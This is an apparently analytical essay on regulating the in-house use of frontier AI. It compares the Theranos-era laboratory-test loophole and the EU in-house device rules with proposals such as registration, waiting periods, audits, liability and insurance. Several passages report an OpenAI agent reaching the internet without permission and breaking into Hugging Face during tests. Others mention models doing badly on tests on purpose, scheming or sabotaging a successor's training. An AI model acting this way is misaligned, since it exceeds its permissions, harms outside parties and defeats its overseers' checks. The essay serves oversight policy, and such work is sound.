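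American medical testing provides a much longer record of what can happen when regulators treat an in-house service more lightly than a product. A laboratory that wants to test patients' blood can buy a kit from a manufacturer or develop its own test. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates kits as medical devices and reviews many of them before sale. For decades it claimed the same authority over tests that a laboratory designs, makes and uses itself, but chose not to use it. When Congress gave the agency power over devices in 1976, such tests were fairly simple and used on a small scale.

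The exemption outlasted those conditions. By 2022, many laboratories were running their own tests on a commercial scale, including cancer tests and prenatal screening. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Congress Must Close the Theranos Lab Test Loophole* (2022) explains that laboratories did not have to register these tests, prove to an independent regulator that they worked, or publicly report patients harmed by wrong results. Pew, which was campaigning for reform, says some women had their breasts removed after a test reported a dangerous gene mutation, and learned only later that the result was wrong.

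Laboratories were still regulated under a separate law, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). According to the Congressional Research Service, CLIA requires laboratories to have certification, qualified staff and regular proficiency checks. The federal agency that runs Medicare enforces the law, but CLIA does not provide for FDA review of a test before patients rely on it.

Theranos, which Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, promised accurate results from a drop of blood. Judge Nguyen (2025) recounts in *USA v. Holmes* that the company only ever used one of its own devices, the Edison machine, on patients' samples, and did so in its own laboratory. The company developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only 12 of them on the Edison. It ran others on machines from outside manufacturers, some of which it had modified.

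Because the Edison tests stayed in one laboratory, Theranos could offer them to the public in Walgreens pharmacies from 2013 without FDA review. The Conversation's *How Theranos' faulty blood tests got to market* reports that the company was producing as many as 890,000 results a year. The FDA did act on the tube that held the blood, which Theranos had shipped for two years as a low-risk device. In 2015 the agency concluded that the tube belonged in a higher class and needed clearance, although it had let Theranos diagnose patients with the machine itself without reviewing it first.

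Employees testified that the Edison repeatedly failed quality checks and that they had told Holmes and her deputy, Ramesh Balwani. One patient tested positive for HIV, but two later tests showed that she did not have the virus. Inspecting the laboratory did expose the danger, but about two years after the public launch. The Medicare agency inspected without warning in late 2015 and found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, and Theranos eventually voided every patient result from the Edison.

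Holmes and Balwani went to prison for fraud, not for using the light regulation, which was lawful. According to FDLI's *United States v. Elizabeth Holmes and Ramesh Balwani*, the indictment alleged that they had presented an FDA submission as voluntary when they knew the agency was requiring one. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients, and the court ordered the pair to repay $452 million for investors' losses. An FDA review might not have stopped people who were willing to fake demonstrations, but Theranos would have had to show the agency evidence of accuracy before it tested the public, and it had little such evidence.

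### The rule that came too late

In 2022 Congress considered a bill to cover both kits and in-house tests but did not pass it. In May 2024 the FDA issued its own rule, which added a few words to its definition of diagnostic products so that they would count as devices "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory". The FDA planned to phase in the requirements over about four years.

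Laboratories and their trade associations sued. On 31 March 2025, a federal court in eastern Texas annulled the rule, holding that a laboratory-developed test is a professional service and not a device. The Act defines a device with words such as "instrument", "apparatus" and "machine". The court read these words as referring only to physical objects and declined to apply them to a service that a laboratory performs at a doctor's request. It also noted that nobody mentioned a role for the FDA when Congress strengthened CLIA in 1988.

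ACS CAN, the advocacy arm of the American Cancer Society, and other patient groups had argued in a brief that the definition of a device is based on what it does, not who made it. That approach is better for patients, who face the same danger from a wrong result whether the laboratory bought the test or built it. But the statute lists tangible things, and the court's reading of those words is defensible. The FDA did not appeal. It restored the old wording in September 2025, according to its *Laboratory Developed Tests*.

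Bradley, Deschauer and Ballingrud, in *District Court Strikes Down FDA's LDT Rule*, expect the decision to encourage challenges to the FDA's control of other "services". An AI developer that analyses scans on its own computers and sells only the diagnosis might bring such a challenge. The argument would not easily apply to the frontier AI laws, because they do not depend on a physical object and California's explicitly mentions internal use.

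The FDA's long restraint also made later regulation harder. Its exemption began as a sensible use of limited staff, but it let an industry grow up around it. By the time the agency tried to end the exemption, the industry had the money to sue and decades of practice to cite. Regulators who leave in-house AI alone for now, while claiming the power to act later, could face the same problem.

### Europe's conditions for in-house tests

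The EU once had a similar exemption. Under its older directives, a device that a hospital made and used itself did not count as put into service, as the British regulator MHRA explains, so the hospital owed none of the usual duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017) reversed the starting point for diagnostic devices. An in-house device now counts as put into service and must always meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. A hospital or similar health institution escapes the remaining duties only if it satisfies a list of conditions:

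- It does not transfer the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale.
- It works under a suitable quality system, reviews its experience with the device and corrects problems.
- It justifies in writing why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs.
- It publishes a declaration that identifies the device and states whether it meets the safety requirements.
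- It explains the device's manufacture and use to the authorities on request.

National authorities may inspect the hospital and restrict particular types of device. They can also use the public declaration to find out that a device exists. American officials lacked that information about in-house tests and still mostly lack it about in-house AI.

Article 6 of the Regulation also covers finished work. A company that keeps a device but uses it commercially to provide a remote diagnostic service to someone in the Union, for instance over the internet, must comply as if it had sold the device. A laboratory in California that emailed results to patients in Paris would have to comply even if its machine never left California.

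It is less clear whether the in-house exemption applies when a company charges patients it treats in person. *Health Institution Exemption*, from IPEM, a British body for medical physicists and engineers, raises the question of whether a private company that charges for care using its in-house device has in effect put the device on the market. It would reserve the exemption for non-profit activities. That seems too strict for a private hospital with one unusual patient group, but the concern is sound, because a paying patient can bear the risk of a device without ever receiving the device itself.

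Theranos would have had trouble with these conditions, because it would have had to publish a declaration about its Edison machine and explain why the ordinary blood tests on the market were not good enough for its patients. It might have argued that it was within the limit on industrial scale because it made only a few machines, since the limit concerns how many devices an institution manufactures, not how many tests it runs. An AI developer could make the same argument about one model that performs millions of tasks.

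A proposed revision of the Regulation would delete that last requirement and let hospitals transfer devices to one another where public health or patient safety justified it, according to a comparison by LabMed, the British association for laboratory medicine. Hospitals would have less paperwork, and patients could benefit from tests that no manufacturer finds profitable. A laboratory could also use its own test even if an equivalent that had passed full review was already on sale.

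## How oversight could attach to the system rather than the sale

A European hospital that builds its own diagnostic test has to meet safety requirements because a wrong result is just as dangerous whether or not anyone sold the test. Several researchers, legislators and AI companies now want similar rules for in-house AI. Their argument has four steps:

1. Developers use their strongest systems in-house before outsiders can, and may never release some of them.
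2. Some serious harms can arise during that use.
3. Duties that begin with a sale or release come too late to prevent those harms.
4. The duties should therefore begin when a developer trains a model, when the model reaches a certain level of ability, or when the developer starts using it.

### Whether the danger starts in-house

There is good evidence that developers keep their strongest models in-house at first. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* used a chart by METR to compare Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models led by an average of about five points on an index of AI capability.

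In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that in-house use can lead to misuse or to a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that merely storing a powerful model's weights creates a risk of theft. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that an in-house model can harm outsiders, though the known damage was modest.

The larger harms are still predictions. IFP, an American think tank, worries that AI research done by AI could advance faster than a company can monitor its models, or give one company far more capable systems than anyone else has. It considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate. Anthropic's own tests suggest that AI has improved faster since its Mythos models, while independent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

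In-house use reaches fewer people and is easier to stop, which is a good reason not to copy every duty that applies to a public chatbot, such as checking users' ages. A model that only employees use cannot encourage a lonely teenager to harm himself, and its developer can switch it off without cutting off customers. But a single agent with access to a company's servers can do serious damage however few people use it, and the ability to stop a model helps only if somebody notices the danger and acts. OpenAI could have ended its hacking tests at any time. Its staff saw an agent reach the internet without permission in late May 2026, but the final shutdown came only in late July.

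In-house use can also affect the public later. Kwon and Casper describe it as upstream of release because a company's choices about how to use AI in its research determine which systems it sells afterwards and how soon.

Rules that apply only to releases could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's release without also delaying further development and in-house use. Suppose a law required six months of testing before release but nothing before in-house use. The developer could spend those months using the model to build its successor, while the public's access fell further behind the company's. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses "behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

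The first three steps of the argument hold up well, although it is uncertain how much harm to expect. The fourth is harder to defend, because a duty that begins earlier is useful only if officials can tell when it has begun and whether the developer has complied.

### What could replace the sale as a trigger

A law can cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computation, as California's does. Developers know this amount in advance and auditors can check it, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. A threshold based on the model's abilities would be a better guide. But someone would have to test the model, and the developer might train it to do badly on the test.

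Kwon and Casper suggest basing oversight on use, so that a duty could begin when a company relies on a system for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. A developer could not then escape the duty by calling the work research, but regulators would depend on the developer to report how it used the system. As an alternative, they suggest that the duty could begin once the total computation spent running a model reaches a limit. That would be easier to check, but a harmless model that summarised meetings all day could reach the limit before a dangerous one that ran for an hour.

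Combining these triggers would make sense. The amount of computation used to train a model could determine which developers must report to the government, and the model's abilities and uses could then determine what precautions it needs. The main proposals differ in who acts and what that party has to know.

| Proposal | Who acts | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The developer files, and an agency keeps the list | Before training or in-house use | The developer's identity, and ideally each model's uses |
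| Testing | The developer or an outside tester | Before staff rely on the model | Test results |
| Waiting period | The developer waits, and an auditor checks | For a fixed number of days before in-house use | A fingerprint of the model and a filing date |
| Outside audit | A licensed auditor | Every year or continuously | The developer's unredacted records |
| Emergency order | A government minister or agency | When a catastrophe looks imminent | Incident reports and auditors' warnings |
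| Company risk limit | Several outside assessors | For each coming period, such as a month | Access like an employee's |

### Registering models and training runs

The earliest registration would take place before a model exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of planned training runs. As risks grew, companies would also have to make a structured case that a run was acceptably safe, and might eventually need approval. Notification should be easy because companies plan these expensive runs well in advance. Approval would be much more burdensome, and officials would have to judge a model whose abilities nobody had yet measured.

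The leading bill in Congress would register companies instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned their June draft into the FRONTIER Act, which went to House committees on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Large developers would have to join a public registry and report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

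The bill would count a company as large only if it had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on development but sold nothing would therefore not have to register. The bill would let officials raise these thresholds but apparently not lower them. Removing the revenue test would be a simple improvement, since spending is a better sign that a company is building something powerful.

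Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, comes closer to registering the model itself. IFP reports that the bill would require developers to tell the government about certain internal-only models, including any that had shown, unprompted, an ability to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Officials would learn that such a model existed even if it had harmed nobody.

Developers can object that such reports would expose trade secrets. Kwon and Casper accept that forced disclosure could lead to leaks. IFP considers the commercial concerns manageable because leading companies probably already know most of the industry-wide technical information. It still opposes a legal duty to publish that information and would require companies to publish only how they manage risk. The objection is weak against a confidential register that records only a model's name, its training computation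 and what staff use it for, but much stronger against a demand for weights or training methods, which a thief could use to copy the model.

### Testing before staff use a model

Stix and colleagues recommend that developers test models for scheming (covertly pursuing their own goals) before using them in-house. A dedicated team would control who could use each model and for what, and a separate board would oversee the team's decisions. The company would share its test results with selected officials.

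A test is of little use if the company can decide for itself what counts as passing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026), who is generally cautious about new regulation, finds tests before in-house use practical in principle but doubts that a laboratory's own assessment would be enough. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* criticizes OpenAI for promising to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until its safeguards met a suitable standard, but never publishing the standard. The post proposes that developers publish their criteria before they need to apply them. This would take little effort and would let outsiders object before a company had money at stake in the result.

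Testing can also take weeks. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the EU's Code of Practice describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent about three of them on active testing. A company whose engineers are waiting for a better model has an incentive to cut such tests short.

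### A fixed wait before in-house use

A waiting period removes that incentive because the company has to wait however quickly it finishes testing. The most detailed version is in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post of 11 November on the forum LessWrong. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. Before using a checkpoint for anything except safety testing, the developer would give an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and then wait a set number of days. The auditor could later compute the hash of the model that staff were using and check whether it matched the one on file, without keeping a copy of the weights.

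Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer files the hash of a checkpoint on 1 March. Its engineers can start using that checkpoint on 31 March. Training can continue in the meantime, but an improved checkpoint filed on 15 March has its own wait, until 14 April. The proposal allows training during the wait partly because a ban would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing.

A legislature would set the wait, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90. The rule would cover a family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A minimum level of ability would keep harmless models exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

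The hash partly solves the problem of constantly changing models, because even a small change to the weights changes the hash. But it doesn't cover what a company connects to the model. A developer could complete the wait with a model that had no internet access, then give it control of a server the next day without changing the hash. An auditor would also need a record of the model's tools and permissions.

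Ten days also looks too short. It is well under the 20 business days in the EU's Code, so outside testers would struggle to finish unless they had started on an earlier checkpoint.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists speed limits on AI that improves itself among five principles for legislation. According to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Amodei proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal AI research, and Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

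Gould and Bostock object that a waiting period would delay progress too little. In their modelling, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. This is a serious objection if waiting periods are meant to gain the "extra year or two" that Amodei has said would greatly reduce the risk, but it matters less if they are meant to give testers enough time to find a dangerous fault.

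The proposed waiting period exempts safety testing, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. It also needs containment rules so that a model under test cannot reach outside systems. After the July incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Lorica is sceptical of broader restrictions but considers security rules for training among the least controversial proposals, and notes that OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access during training.

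### Older models, public models and the meaning of AI research

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would go further than Amodei and allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to work on AI research. The public would then usually get a model before it could help build the next one. The delay would also give developers more time to discover whether a model was inclined to sabotage its successor's training.

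Brinton's simpler rule would let companies use only publicly released models for their own research and development. This would remove the advantage of keeping the best model in-house. But it could push a company to release a model that was dangerous in the wrong hands just so its own researchers could use it. Lorica adds that months of public use might not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems.

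Rules about AI research also need to define it. Lorica asks whether the definition would include using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or having an agent run experiments and choose the best results. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify such work "with some iteration", but accepts that exceptions for safety research might make the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. IFP would first identify the activities likely to create severe risks and set thresholds for them.

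A waiting period for all in-house use, as annawang proposes, largely avoids this dispute. Officials would have to define safety testing, but not decide whether an engineer who fixed a slow program was advancing AI research. But the rule would also delay harmless work, such as using a new model to draft emails.

### Whether the work would move abroad

Developers could respond to strict rules by moving work to another country, or fall behind competitors already there. IFP warns that rules enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Amodei opposes a complete halt to AI development partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

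The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese companies by four to eight months, but that the Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped. Much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, so slowing the leaders would slow their followers too. The estimate is uncertain, but even if it is too optimistic, waiting a few weeks would use up only part of the lead. The estimate offers much less support for an American pause lasting years.

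A law can also cover a company that moves its computers abroad. The FRONTIER Act would apply to anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained a sufficiently large model, so it is not clear that an American developer could escape it by renting servers in another country. A foreign company with no American business would be much harder to reach.

### Auditors who can see the records

The FRONTIER Act would require developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed outside auditor. The auditor could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether, with the company's precautions in place, its models' expected benefits outweighed their catastrophic risk. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. This audit goes well beyond the one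 in Illinois, which checks whether a company follows its own framework.

Some in the industry have objected to the cost and intrusion. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports criticism of the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its rules on sharing data. Lorica raises a more troubling problem, which is that an AI auditor would depend on the developer for its fees. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks likewise paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many bad mortgage investments received top ratings. The bill would require a congressional watchdog to report annually on the auditors' independence. It would be safer for the regulator to choose the auditor and collect the fee from the developer, because the developer could not then replace an auditor it disliked.

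Audits also require scarce skills. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's proposals for relying on measurement methods, risk thresholds and expert assessors that mostly do not exist yet. Lorica expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand these systems. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and to let it place staff inside the leading companies.

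Anthropic has already given outside evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require such arrangements. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's message to the companies as "police yourselves". Voluntary access lets evaluators and companies learn how to work together, but a company can withdraw it when the findings become inconvenient.

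### The power to stop in-house use

If an inspector finds a dangerous model, someone needs the authority to stop it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

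These powers would apply directly to in-house models, but only in extreme cases. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California does. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that officials would see a lot under the bill but could act only on large events. An agent that had broken into one company and might break into others would probably not justify an order. A power to stop one test for a few days on weaker evidence would have been more useful in July.

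Kwon and Casper suggest another way to enforce duties on in-house AI use: restricting a company's sales until it complies. This would put pressure on OpenAI or Anthropic, which earn their money from customers, but not on a laboratory that sells nothing. For that laboratory, an agency would need the power to impose fines or order a shutdown.

The FRONTIER Act would also replace the state laws on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports, though it would preserve generally applicable laws. The public would get one national system with stronger powers, but states would lose the chance to try different ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats will control both chambers from January.

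### Regulating the company instead of each model

A developer may run dozens of variants of a model, each changing every week. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan therefore argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to the companies that spend the most on AI development and cover how they manage risk as a whole. A regulator would ask who can start a dangerous test, who can stop it and whether warnings reach that person. These questions matter as much when a model is used in-house as after its release. They are closely relevant to OpenAI's situation before the Hugging Face break-in, when its teams had not fully shared what they knew.

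The AI Futures Project has proposed the most ambitious version. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company will cause an irreversible catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep the average below a limit. The company could choose how, for instance by using a safer but less efficient design, monitoring its agents more closely or slowing down.

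The project's example limit is a 1% risk of catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 17 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%. The project admits that the limit is far higher than aviation standards allow, but believes that unregulated development would be even more dangerous.

The main weakness is the estimates. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a monthly risk, and companies would press assessors to report low numbers. The project acknowledges that a hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. It offers a simpler alternative, which is to require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. Auditors could check those figures more easily, but a company could meet them and still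 use the remaining 5% recklessly.

Economic theory gives some support to limiting how fast a technology grows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator that does not know how quickly a developer learns about a technology's dangers, and finds that an adaptive cap on growth gives the best guarantee in the worst case. To apply this result to AI, a regulator would need a reliable measure of growth, and nobody has agreed on one.

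For now, company-level rules seem most useful for governance and security, where an auditor can check what people did. A numerical limit on catastrophic risk is reasonable to experiment with, but it is a poor basis for fines until different assessors can reach similar answers about the same company.

### One liability standard for every form

A legislature could also make a developer liable for physical harm from its AI on the same terms whether it sold the system, hosted it or used it in-house. Bruce Schneier's proposal to treat AI agents like human employees would have much the same effect, because employers are liable even for staff who never deal with customers.

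LawAI, a legal research institute, considers well-designed liability suited to uncertain conditions and compatible with innovation. It calls legal protections that would limit developers' existing liability a "risky bet". Lorica objects that courts may struggle to distinguish a fault in a model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. This problem matters least when AI is used in-house, because the same company developed and deployed the model.

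A uniform standard would still achieve little on its own. In the earlier invented example of a $10 million injury, a developer's expected liability was $80,000 for hosted software and $6,000 for in-house use. If an in-house claim became as easy to win as a hosted one, the $6,000 would rise only to $10,000, because victims would still trace the harm to the developer only 10% of the time. If the standard stayed the same but victims traced the harm 60% of the time, expected liability would rise to $36,000.

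Existing incident reports go to officials and are mostly confidential, so a hospital doesn't learn from them who ran the agent that disrupted its network. A duty to notify the people an in-house system has harmed would therefore help them more than a new legal standard would. Notification is largely meant to make lawsuits possible, though developers may fear them.

### Losses that no developer could pay

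For the worst harms, a legislature could impose strict liability instead of waiting for courts to decide whether in-house AI is abnormally dangerous. A claimant would then only have to prove that the developer's system caused the catastrophe. The usual objection is that developers would abandon useful work because they would be liable even if they had been careful, but a more basic problem is that they could not pay for the damage.

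Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 0.1% risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million a year. If a precaution costing $200 million a year would remove the risk, society would gain a net $800 million a year, but the developer would lose a net $150 million. A stricter legal standard cannot make the developer pay more than it is worth, and a large enough disaster might leave no working courts.

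In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. The developer would then pay for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened, while it still had money.

In the example, the developer could never pay for $950 million of the expected annual harm. If near misses that revealed the danger led to one successful lawsuit every ten years on average, each award would need to include $9.5 billion in punitive damages to raise the developer's expected annual liability to the full $1 billion in expected harm. The $200 million precaution would then be well worth buying.

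American law makes this difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a near miss cost its victim $5 million, punitive damages would normally have to stay below $50 million. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the case, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would need new legislation or a substantial change in doctrine.

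A legislature could instead impose a penalty payable to the state, which would avoid some of these limits. Officials would still have to estimate the chance of a disaster that had not happened, and a small error in that estimate could change the penalty by billions of dollars. A possible $9.5 billion penalty would also give developers a powerful reason to hide near misses. OpenAI published a detailed account of the July incident, and might have disclosed less if each admission had increased such a penalty. Any such penalty should therefore be much lower for a developer that reports promptly, and severe for one that conceals an incident.

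### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. Developers of in-house models would have to show a policy before training or first use, because there would be no sale at which to check for one. The insurer could inspect the developer's safeguards, charge a higher premium if the testing environment was weak, or refuse cover, which would block the training or use.

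Lorica finds the idea interesting but doubts that a market would work while insurers have so little historical data. That doubt is reasonable, especially now that some insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. Independent testing could help insurers compare developers, as Lorica acknowledges, but it could not show how often a new kind of disaster would occur.

Nuclear power offers a partial model. Under the Price-Anderson Act, American reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident's damages exceed that coverage. Leading AI developers could form a similar pool, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. But the nuclear scheme caps the industry's liability at about $16 billion, which would cover 1.6% of a $1 trillion loss. A cap on AI developers' liability would restore much of the incentive problem that insurance was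 supposed to solve.

Compulsory insurance is more promising for accidents costing millions or a few billion dollars. It would ensure that a start-up could pay an injured patient and would bring an outside inspector into a laboratory with no customers. For losses too large for any insurer to cover, the public would have to rely on officials who could find and stop the danger before it caused harm.
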